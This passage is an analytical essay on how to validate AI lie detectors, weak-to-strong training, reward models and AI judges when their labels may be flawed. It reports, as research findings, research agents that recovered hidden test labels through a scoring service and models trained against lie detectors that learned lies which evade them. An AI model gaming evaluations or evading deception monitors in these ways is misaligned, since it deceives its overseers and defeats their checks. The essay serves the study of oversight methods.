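If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, even a perfect detector scores 0.90. A score of 0.98 therefore means either that the labels are almost all correct or that the detector reproduces many of their errors.

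The only direct evidence of GPT-5's accuracy is a comparison with one human annotator, on ten examples in most categories and five in another. Agreement ranged from 60% on games to 100% on sycophancy, and the published rates imply 53 matches out of 65 overall (82%). If the annotator was right in every disagreement, and GPT-5's errors were equally common among lies and honest replies, a perfect detector would score about 0.82 against GPT-5's labels. A detector that copied GPT-5 exactly would score 1.00 against those labels, but its true AUROC would be about 0.82. If GPT-5 was right in every disagreement, the 0.98 is accurate. The published figures are compatible with either case and with anything in between.

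The detector and GPT-5 may share some errors. Kohli, and separately Hossain and colleagues, found that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. One of the four prompts that Hopkins and colleagues tried also gave the detector the categories and definitions that GPT-5 had used for labelling. Those definitions count exaggeration, evasion and half-truths as lies, so a detector that receives them learns what GPT-5 counts as a lie, whether or not the definitions are right. In some debate scenarios, the system prompt openly told the model to lie, and Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor with all the information could trivially detect these cases.

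On the other hand, GPT-5 saw the ground truth and Qwen did not, so Qwen must have worked out at least some of the answers from the transcript or its own knowledge. The smallest models did little better than chance on the same questions, so copying the definitions alone can't be enough. However, a more capable model would agree with GPT-5 more often both when GPT-5 is right and when it makes a mistake that any capable language model would make.

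One of the prompts contains no definitions of lying, so comparing its results with those from the prompt that includes GPT-5's definitions would measure the effect of the shared wording. Several people could also label a random sample of a few hundred transcripts without seeing either model's verdict. If Qwen's verdicts match GPT-5's in most of the cases where these people agree that GPT-5 was wrong, much of Qwen's score is agreement between models.

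### A contest won by checking facts

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and two partners ran *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest to build the best lie detector. It used the definition of lying from Liars' Bench. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month and finished second on the public leaderboards, later published a retrospective.

The suspect models had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect and use a trusted judge, the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. The other track also gave them access to the suspect's activations and output probabilities. The two validation datasets were Iris and Notus, and the organisers supplied baselines, including a plain AI judge.

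EleutherAI's detector first has the trusted judge answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, and treats the judge's answer as correct. The judge then rewrites the suspect's reply as a numbered list of factual claims, without the persona or the hedging. Finally, the judge uses its own knowledge to decide whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It does this twice, with the options in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second option. Its instructions are to call a reply deceptive if even one confident claim is false.

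| Suspect model | Plain judge on Iris | EleutherAI on Iris | Plain judge on Notus | EleutherAI on Notus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

*AUROC without access to the suspect's internals.*

The plain judge averaged 0.96 on Iris, which left almost no room for improvement, but was close to chance on Notus. A team that had tested only on Iris could easily have concluded that lie detection was nearly solved.

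EleutherAI's method works only if the judge can answer the question correctly. One suspect in the development data gives Laramie as the capital of Wyoming. A judge that gives the correct answer, Cheyenne, can catch this lie without any insight into the suspect. A judge that also gives Laramie would pass the lie and flag an honest reply. If a judge can correctly answer a share *k* of the questions and flags replies at random for the rest, its AUROC is (1 + k)/2, which is 0.95 for a judge that can answer 90% of the questions and 0.55 for one that can answer 10%.

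The same small model did well on Notus with EleutherAI's procedure, so the plain judge probably had the knowledge it needed there but failed to use it. EleutherAI's figures may be somewhat high, because teams could submit every 30 minutes and adjust their detectors to the scores. EleutherAI recognised this risk and built a broader set of 28 tests to choose between versions. Another team scored a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.90 in the first week, against EleutherAI's 0.71, but the organisers disqualified it for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. The higher score fits the idea that the judge's knowledge matters, though the two methods may have differed in other ways.

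EleutherAI then ran an experiment in which nobody could tell from the wording of the model's reply whether it was a lie. It asked Gemma 3 several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the others.

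Three AI judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. EleutherAI found that it could predict the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82, from whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question. Among only the questions the judge could answer, or only those it couldn't, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from chance. When one of the two models didn't know an answer, the chance that the other didn't know it either rose from roughly 23% to 96%. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew.

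This is a reasonable way to guess, and it could be useful where the two models have the same knowledge. But it would fail where a more capable suspect has knowledge the judge lacks. Smith and colleagues make the same point about a monitor that catches false answers because it has the correct ones. Such a monitor depends entirely on its own knowledge, so a "deception detector" adds little. In the audit's terms, the method can support a substitute claim for questions the judge can answer, but an extension claim needs evidence from questions the judge gets wrong.

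Other teams can run this experiment's control by deleting the suspect's reply, or replacing it with the same sentence in every transcript, and scoring the detector again. Whatever score remains comes from the question and the surrounding context.

Reading activations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. EleutherAI tested five simple probes after the contest, and each was significantly worse than chance on at least one new dataset, giving lower deception scores to lies than to honest replies. One of the organisers' baseline probes scored 0.85 on Iris for Qwen 3.5 and 0.34 for Gemma 3. So a team could use trusted labels to choose the right sign for such a probe on one dataset and still have it wrong on the next.

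### Aiming at known falsehoods instead of intent

One reply is that detectors could look for known falsehoods instead of intent. A known falsehood is a statement that contradicts what the model believes, whatever its reason for making it. Smith and colleagues take this idea seriously. Known falsehoods are much easier to produce in experiments than strategic deception, and a model that deceives strategically has to be able to state them. An investigator could also ask the model direct questions after a task and run the detector on its answers, so that the model would have to make a false statement to hide something.

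Hopkins and colleagues told GPT-5 to ignore intent and look only for conflict with the evidence, so their labels are a fair test of whether dropping intent makes labelling easy. A quarter of the labels still changed, and GPT-5 and the human annotator still disagreed on about one example in five. Dropping intent removes one source of doubt, and it works well for plain facts that a model states reliably when asked. But labellers still have to establish what the model believes, so the Qwen prompt and false answers that a model gives by reflex are just as confusing as before.

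A lie detector also has to target statements the model *knows* are false, because honest mistakes are much easier to find. EleutherAI's detector flags confident false claims, and nothing in its main steps distinguishes a lie from a sincere error. Testing whether a detector makes this distinction requires similar false replies from models that did and didn't know the truth. Many test sets compare lies only with correct answers, so a fact-checker can score as well on them as a lie detector.

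Even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would flag fiction, sarcasm and open pretence. EleutherAI cites a reply that Liars' Bench counts as a lie, although the model first says that Ankara is in Turkey and that it will now answer deceptively. Suppose that, out of 1,000 replies, one is strategic deception and 20 are knowingly false for harmless reasons. A detector that flagged all 21 would have a precision of less than 5% for strategic deception. That might be acceptable if people review the flagged replies, but it would be a serious problem if developers used the detector to label training data automatically.

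The detector would also miss deception that involves no false statement. A research agent can leave out an experiment that failed or present weak evidence as strong. EleutherAI expects such omissions and distortions to matter more as agents take on longer tasks. Follow-up questions help only if someone thinks to ask about the missing experiment, and the model can still give an evasive answer.

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *SynthDeception* (2026), by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. *SynthDeception* summarises an earlier study in which probes trained on FIBS, a large deception dataset, detected deception and sabotage better than frontier AI monitors in simulated agent tasks. If probes trained on falsehoods can help to catch sabotage, developers may not need to settle what counts as intent before using them. However, the probes had access to the agent's activations, while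 the monitors were given only its actions. A fairer test of whether the probes detect statements the agent knows are false would include agents that report a false result because they misread it.

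## Training strong models on weak supervision

A lie detector that works by checking facts fails when the model being tested knows more than the judge. Weak-to-strong training, which trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, is designed for that imbalance. If it works, people could train a sabotage detector on their own unreliable labels and end up with one that is more reliable than they are.

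Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise models much smarter than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a small language model as the supervisor in place of people.

### The experiment and its score

The researchers first train the small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset, then have it label the other half. Next, they train a large model, called the student, on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. The main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

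PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%. The student has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

Every part of this calculation depends on correct answers to the student's own task. The researchers use them to grade all three models and to train two of them, the supervisor and the ceiling. A team whose task nobody can judge could neither calculate a PGR nor make a supervisor in this way. The small model was trained on correct answers to questions as hard as the ones it labels, but an engineer who can check only short scripts has had no correct answers to learn from on a 100,000-line system.

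PGR is also easy to misread because it is a ratio. In the example, one more percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR, but it would add 0.25 if the ceiling were 64%. Training the ceiling model badly also raises the PGR. If the large model had reached only 70% when trained on the correct answers, the same student would have a PGR of 0.5.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, then among the strongest available. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with a PGR near zero for the weakest supervisors. For a reward model trained on ChatGPT comparison data, PGR was only about 0.1.

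Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a term to the training loss that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term does contain a little outside information, because it treats exactly half of each batch as positive, which suits datasets the researchers had balanced using the answer key. They report that this assumption usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. For unbalanced data, they suggest estimating the proportion of positives from the supervisor's predictions.

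### Knowing when to stop

A student much stronger than its supervisor often improves early in training and then gets worse. It first learns the task and later starts to fit the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it has seen every example once. The best time to stop training is just before performance declines, but finding that point requires knowing which labels are wrong.

Burns and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy against the correct answers peaked gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. It was also about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels peaked, which any team could do. In the 60-to-80 example, those gains would be 3 points and 2 points of accuracy. For the reward model, stopping at peak accuracy against the correct answers raised PGR by about 5 points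 over training to the end.

They called this "cheating" and said that it isn't a valid method. Their main language results come from runs that stopped on the supervisor's labels, and their main chess and reward-model runs did not stop early at all. The comparison is still useful because it measures how much the oracle contributes at one step of the pipeline, which few papers do. It also shows that a better method can depend less on the oracle. Where the student was much stronger than the supervisor, using correct answers instead of weak labels to decide when to stop added about 15 points with ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence term.

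The influence of correct answers during development is harder to measure. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues disclose that they scored student models against the correct answers many times while working on their methods. They held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks throughout the project, and tuned settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. Good results on the held-out tasks support the claim that methods developed where answers are known also work on new tasks. But the researchers made both groups of tasks by turning popular benchmarks into balanced yes-or-no questions, so the held-out tasks were fairly similar to the others.

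EleutherAI later repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It split each dataset into four parts. The supervisor learned from correct answers in the first part and labelled the second for the student. EleutherAI used the supervisor's predictions on the third part to decide when to stop training, and used the correct answers in the fourth only for grading. PGR, calculated from AUROC instead of accuracy, was positive on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on using correct answers to decide when to stop training.

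EleutherAI tried to strengthen the effect by training a second student on the first one's labels, removing examples that a probe flagged as suspicious and using other loss functions, but nothing helped consistently. The confidence term did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, though statistical tests gave only weak evidence of a typical benefit. Because results varied so much between tasks, EleutherAI concluded that someone has to verify each case of good generalisation with "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision".

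### Borrowing answers from other tasks

Newer methods try to work out which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and learn to do this from correct answers on other datasets. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. They make the classifier's training labels by comparing the student's answers to ARC, a set of science questions, with the answer key. On the target task, the student learns from its own answer when the classifier's score is above 0.8. Otherwise it learns from the supervisor's label, which Lang and colleagues first adjust towards the labels of similar questions.

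With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, the method beat every tested alternative on three datasets. One check suggests that selection explains only part of this advantage. That version trained the student on the ARC knowledge labels alongside its main task, without using the classifier to select anything.

| Target dataset | PGR, plain training | PGR, classifier trained but not used | PGR, full method |
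|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The unused classifier accounts for about three quarters of the gain over plain training on SciQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. These shares are rough, because the difference on SciQ is less than two points of accuracy. Even so, a student trained on labels derived from ARC's answer key has an advantage over one trained without them, and a fair comparison would give every method the same ARC data.

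The classifier also has to work on the new task. When Lang and colleagues trained it on ARC, its AUROC was 0.89 on SciQ and 0.79 on BoolQ, close to its scores when trained on those datasets themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.69 when trained on GSM8K itself. They call this decent generalisation overall, which is fair for the easier sets, but GSM8K is one of the two hardest, and they could detect the failure there only because it has an answer key. A team using the classifier on maths problems it couldn't check would have trained the student on its own answers to an almost random selection of them.

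Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, take a similar approach. Their filter uses the supervisor's activations to estimate whether each label is right, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels. They call the results "near-lossless" because in many settings the student was statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the same number of correct answers. For multiple-choice questions, the filter learned from one labelled benchmark and worked on others. For chess, it learned from labelled puzzles in the same collection as the target puzzles, so the chess result doesn't support even an extension claim. They justify the approach on the grounds that labels are often plentiful for easy, well-studied tasks and scarce for hard ones. They acknowledge that it has limited use where there is no ground truth, and that the filter gets worse when the task format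 changes.

A PGR can mislead because it leaves out what the student could do before training. In one multiple-choice experiment, the supervisor scored 52.6%, the ceiling was 87.0% and the largest student scored 79.4% with no training. By the usual formula, that untrained student has a PGR of 0.78, although it has learned nothing from the supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor. In the original chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any training, which a positive PGR could hide.

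Second, the ceiling may understate what the student can do. The largest student solved 44.1% of the chess puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 39.9% for the copy trained on correct answers, which sets the ceiling. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the selection of puzzles. Training the copy on a better selection would have raised the ceiling and reduced the share of the gap recovered.

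### Automated researchers and unlimited scoring

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. As a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

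The agents had no labels, but they had unlimited access to a scoring service that returned a PGR for each set of predictions. Some agents used the service to recover test labels.

The scores still revealed information about the removed labels, because the service used those labels to calculate each score. If two sets of predictions get different scores, the difference can come only from the labels of the questions on which they disagree. A test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 1,001 possible accuracy scores, so a single score can carry up to about 10 bits of information about the answer key. An "accepted" or "rejected" decision can carry up to one bit. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) counts such decisions for this reason when it limits the errors that a reused test set can cause.

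A researcher who never tries to recover labels still uses this information by keeping whatever scores well, as the team that tried 40 worthless detectors did. Suppose 500 versions of a student all have a true accuracy of 65%, and their scores on 1,000 test questions vary independently. The best of them will score about 69.6% on average. With the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 80%, selection alone raises the PGR from 0.25 to 0.48. The gain would be smaller if the versions were similar to one another, but it can build up if each round starts from the last winner. One agent deliberately trained models from many random starting points, kept the best scorer and used it to train the next generation.

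This is why Wen and colleagues write that "our test set is a validation set". In the audit's terms, its labels had become tuning labels. The researchers found that limiting submissions suppressed the abuses only at very low limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. The researchers recommend testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

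Repeated scoring does not necessarily ruin a result. Machine-learning researchers have reused public benchmarks for years, and their improvements have mostly carried over to fresh test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why, using Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, but it also finds that the same agents can overfit when they have access to the validation data. The agents in the April experiment were actively trying to raise the score, so the experience of human researchers may not apply to them.

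Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on maths and code, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, probably because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor on code.

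A team whose task has no labels could not run the agents' search on it, but could run the search on a labelled task and carry the winning method over. The maths and code results are therefore more relevant to that team than the 0.97. They are encouraging, and labels leaked from the chat test could not have produced them. They may still be somewhat too high if the researchers used maths and code scores to choose the settings. Both datasets also contained shortcuts. On maths, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that used such shortcuts. However, these methods also did well on the harder test questions meant to check generalisation, so a new test set built in the same way would not have exposed them.

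The production trial was less successful. The researchers used one method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which replies people find helpful, and the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report, the trial used a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the base model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of prompting it to compare replies. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

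A later project by some of the same researchers kept better track of what each test set had influenced. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against known problems such as deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. Once they had used that benchmark to pick a method for further study, they counted it as a validation set. The final test was a separate audit using simulated conversations, which had played no part in any choice. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150.

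### The case for the experiment as a proxy

The defence of using known answers to study truth probes also applies here. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that only superhuman models can solve, and say they use such labels for "scientific and evaluation purposes". Training the supervisor on correct answers is just a convenient way to make it better than chance but clearly worse than the student. The experiment needs no human labellers, works with almost any pair of models, and can be repeated quickly on many tasks. Wen and colleagues could give the problem to agents only because a computer can score the results.

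This defence works for the claim that weak-to-strong generalisation exists and that some methods increase it. How far the results apply to people supervising stronger models depends on how closely the small model's mistakes resemble human ones. Burns and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their design. Their students were not especially good at imitating small models, and larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did. But future models will have trained on huge amounts of human writing, and may be very good at predicting what a person would say.

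They tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to almost zero with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. Another experiment compared two kinds of supervisor with the same accuracy. The student barely improved on the supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, but did much better when the mistakes were random. A reviewer who misses every case of one sabotage technique is closer to the first kind. A high PGR with a small model as supervisor is therefore weak evidence that a student would improve on that reviewer, even if the team never used the answer key to stop training or choose a method.

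The students may also have been trained on the tasks before. Simple science questions almost certainly appear in GPT-4's training data with correct answers from people, whereas superhuman knowledge would not. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by using student image models previously trained without any labels. An older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6% supervised a student that reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. The effect therefore doesn't require a student whose earlier training included the correct answers.

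The concern about human mistakes can also be tested. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models on tasks that adults can grade. The labels would then contain real human errors, and researchers could still check what the student model had learned against the correct answers.

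## Reward models and AI judges

Training on fallible human judgement is already routine, because developers do it whenever they build a reward model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that raters prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

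If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 73%. The training loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). With these scores, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer has the higher score and 1.31 if it has the lower one.

The simplest test is to set some pairs aside and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. This fairly tests whether the model can predict raters' choices. The test is circular if the developers use it to claim that the model can identify the better answer where raters can't, because the same kind of rater supplied both the training labels and the test labels.

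Collecting more ratings helps only with random mistakes. If each rater picks the worse answer 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five picks the better answer 94% of the time. But if all raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the majority will too, however many raters there are. A reward model that learns this preference will score higher on the withheld pairs than one that doesn't.

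### Where RewardBench 2 gets its answers

A benchmark can avoid this problem if something other than a rater's choice determines which answers are correct. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five, the reward model has to score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

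| Domain | Prompts | What decides the correct answer | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o's label, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agrees | Spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program that tests the constraint | Every item |
| Maths | 183 | A majority vote among AI answers, with an AI model matching answers to it | Every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applying written rubrics | Every item |
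| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | The method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Questions the researchers wrote with AI help | Manual verification |

Of these, Factuality is the closest to a detector for wrong answers, and it relies most on AI judges. GPT-4o classified the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed.

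This is a sensible filter, but the disagreement rate doesn't determine how many of the remaining labels are wrong. Suppose each item has only two possible labels. If the two models are equally accurate and make independent errors, 30% disagreement means that each is wrong about 18% of the time, and about 5% of the remaining labels are wrong. But the models would also disagree on 30% of items if both were wrong on 10% and each alone was wrong on another 15%, and then about 14% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

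GPT-4o also supplied the training labels for some of the reward models in the study. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections, one with 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o and the other with 80,000 from existing datasets, using five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on GPT-4o's preferences gave factuality scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher. On maths, where people had checked every item, neither collection was consistently better. We would expect this pattern if the reward models had learned GPT-4o's mistakes about facts, but it could also arise if GPT-4o's preferences contain more useful information about facts.

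Results on other tasks suggest that the factuality labels are mostly sound. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven tasks, most of which have answer keys or automatic tests. The reward models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with their results on these tasks, and the factuality domain predicted those results best.

The benchmark was much worse at predicting how useful a reward model is in training. One reward model that scored 49.8 raised a language model's average test result from 54.1 to 60.2, while another that scored 72.9 raised it only to 54.5. The second reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but was used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a separately trained version of the same base model. Malik and colleagues identify this kind of mismatch as the main cause of such failures. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models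 for RLHF* (2024), found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Developers also use the new benchmark to improve judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of the benchmark's items to develop written guidance for AI judges and another 1,263 to test that guidance. The two sets don't overlap, but the same process labelled both. If the guidance led a judge to repeat the factual errors that GPT-4o and Claude share, the judge's test score would rise.

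### Declaring one model correct

Researchers who study what happens when a model trains against a flawed reward model need to know the true quality of the model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and defined its scores as the true quality. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. When they optimised answers against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

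The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so the researchers could measure exactly how far the proxy's scores diverged from them. This is a good way to study over-optimisation, and it would work just as well if the gold model's scores were a poor measure of quality. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether people's preferences are a good guide to quality. If the gold and proxy models both give higher scores to confident wrong answers, the experiment counts those answers as good.

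### When one model writes, labels and grades

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of raters, and sometimes the judge also writes the answers used to train other models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours student models trained on answers the judge wrote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

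For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate its own teacher gives it with the average of the win rates from the two teachers:

leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The published figure is the mean for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. A real difference in quality between the students doesn't produce a positive score if it affects both judges' win rates equally.

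| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students: Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 2.5 14B students: Arena-Hard / AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% / 18.4% | 37.1% / 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% / 19.8% | 25.4% / 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 2.3% |

*Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 are two sets of test questions.*

These effects are large. If both students average a 50% win rate, a score of 28.7% means each teacher gives its own student about 64% and the other's student about 36%. The bias grew with the share of training data the teacher had written and was strongest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as formatting.

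The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama can't rule out a bias that the two judges share, because the measure only compares the judges with each other. If both reward the same features of style, each will favour the other's student as much as its own, and the score will be zero.

Reward models have a milder version of this bias. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model tends to rank answers from its own starting model, or closely related models, higher than other reward models do. Partly for this reason, their benchmark uses answers from 20 models. A safety team could reduce the problem by using different model families to write the transcripts, label them and grade the detector. However, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that judges from different companies also share errors.

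### A judge that overrules its answer key

Giving the judge an answer key should break the loop if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing the correct answer in the key with a wrong one. The judges had to decide whether an answer matched the key, so they should have accepted answers that matched the wrong key and rejected correct ones. The researchers tested thirteen judges on four sets of questions. In one version, they chose the wrong answer at random from the answers to other questions, keeping the same type of answer, such as a person's name.

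On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original key to 49.8% with the random replacements. A judge that called every answer incorrect would have scored 50%. Accuracy fell more for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, by 59.8 and 57.6 points. It fell less for a Qwen model that reasons before answering, from 99.0% to 85.2%, and for GPT-5, from 97.6% to 95.3%. Stronger instructions to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

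Ignoring an absurd answer key is often sensible. A more worrying case for validation is when the key is correct and the judge is mistaken. In one experiment relevant to this case, the researchers took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original key, and used the judge's answer as the replacement key. Accuracy was almost the same with either key. They conclude that judges grade reliably when the key matches their beliefs. But the original key contradicted the judge's answer, so the result also suggests that judges often accept a correct key they had disagreed with, perhaps because they were unsure of their own answers.

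GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the main comparisons. This is mildly reassuring about the lie labels discussed earlier, which GPT-5 produced with access to the ground truth, although deciding whether a reply is a lie is harder than matching an answer to a key. A team can run the same test on its own judge by swapping some of the answers in the key. The team doesn't need to know the true answers, because the correct verdict depends only on whether the answer being judged matches the key.

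### Spending trusted labels where a detector raises an alarm

Other pipelines openly depend on trusted judgement. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies one called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). It assumes that cheap labellers prefer lies they don't notice, while expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth. Expensive labellers first mark a small set of responses (5% of the data in most experiments) as truthful or deceptive. A probe trained on these labels then screens the rest, sending the responses it flags to an expensive labeller and the others to a cheap one. The final model is trained on the resulting preferences.

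The experiments simulate the labellers with the Bradley-Terry formula. An undetected lie has a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labeller therefore prefers an undetected lie to a truthful response 73% of the time, and a detected lie to a truthful response about 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%).

In the audit's terms, this is a substitute claim, because the probe saves the expensive labellers from reading everything, so training it on their labels is legitimate. The scheme assumes that enough effort will reveal the lie. This always holds in the experiments, because every lie in the dataset, DolusChat, contradicts something stated in the conversation. In one example, according to the system prompt, an app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive reply to an executive is that nothing unusual has happened.

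Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 responses are lies and that the expensive labellers can recognise only 80 of them. Lies like the other 20 are labelled truthful in the probe's training data, so the probe learns to pass them. If the probe flags one anyway, the labeller clears it. If the probe caught 72 of the 80 recognisable lies, the team would measure a sensitivity of 90%, but the pipeline would have caught only 72% of all lies. Training would then favour the kind of lie that nobody caught. If the team used the same labellers to grade the final model, the model could appear to have become more honest while telling more of these lies.

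Even with labellers who could always find the lie, the results depended on how Cundy and Gleave trained the model. Some models that learned from scores on their own responses lied in ways that evaded the detector more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector was sensitive enough, or when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong enough. Models that learned from fixed pairs of responses lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivities.

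GPT-4o helped write DolusChat and also graded the final models. This overlap is less of a concern than in the leakage experiments, because the evidence for each lie is in the conversation. GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's in 91% of cases.

A year later, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the data used for fine-tuning, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high for a detector with 99% sensitivity. Training may have favoured the lies that the detector misses, or the model's own responses may have differed from the text used to measure that sensitivity. Deception was again more common when the detector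 was less sensitive, though the relationship was weaker than in the 2025 experiments.

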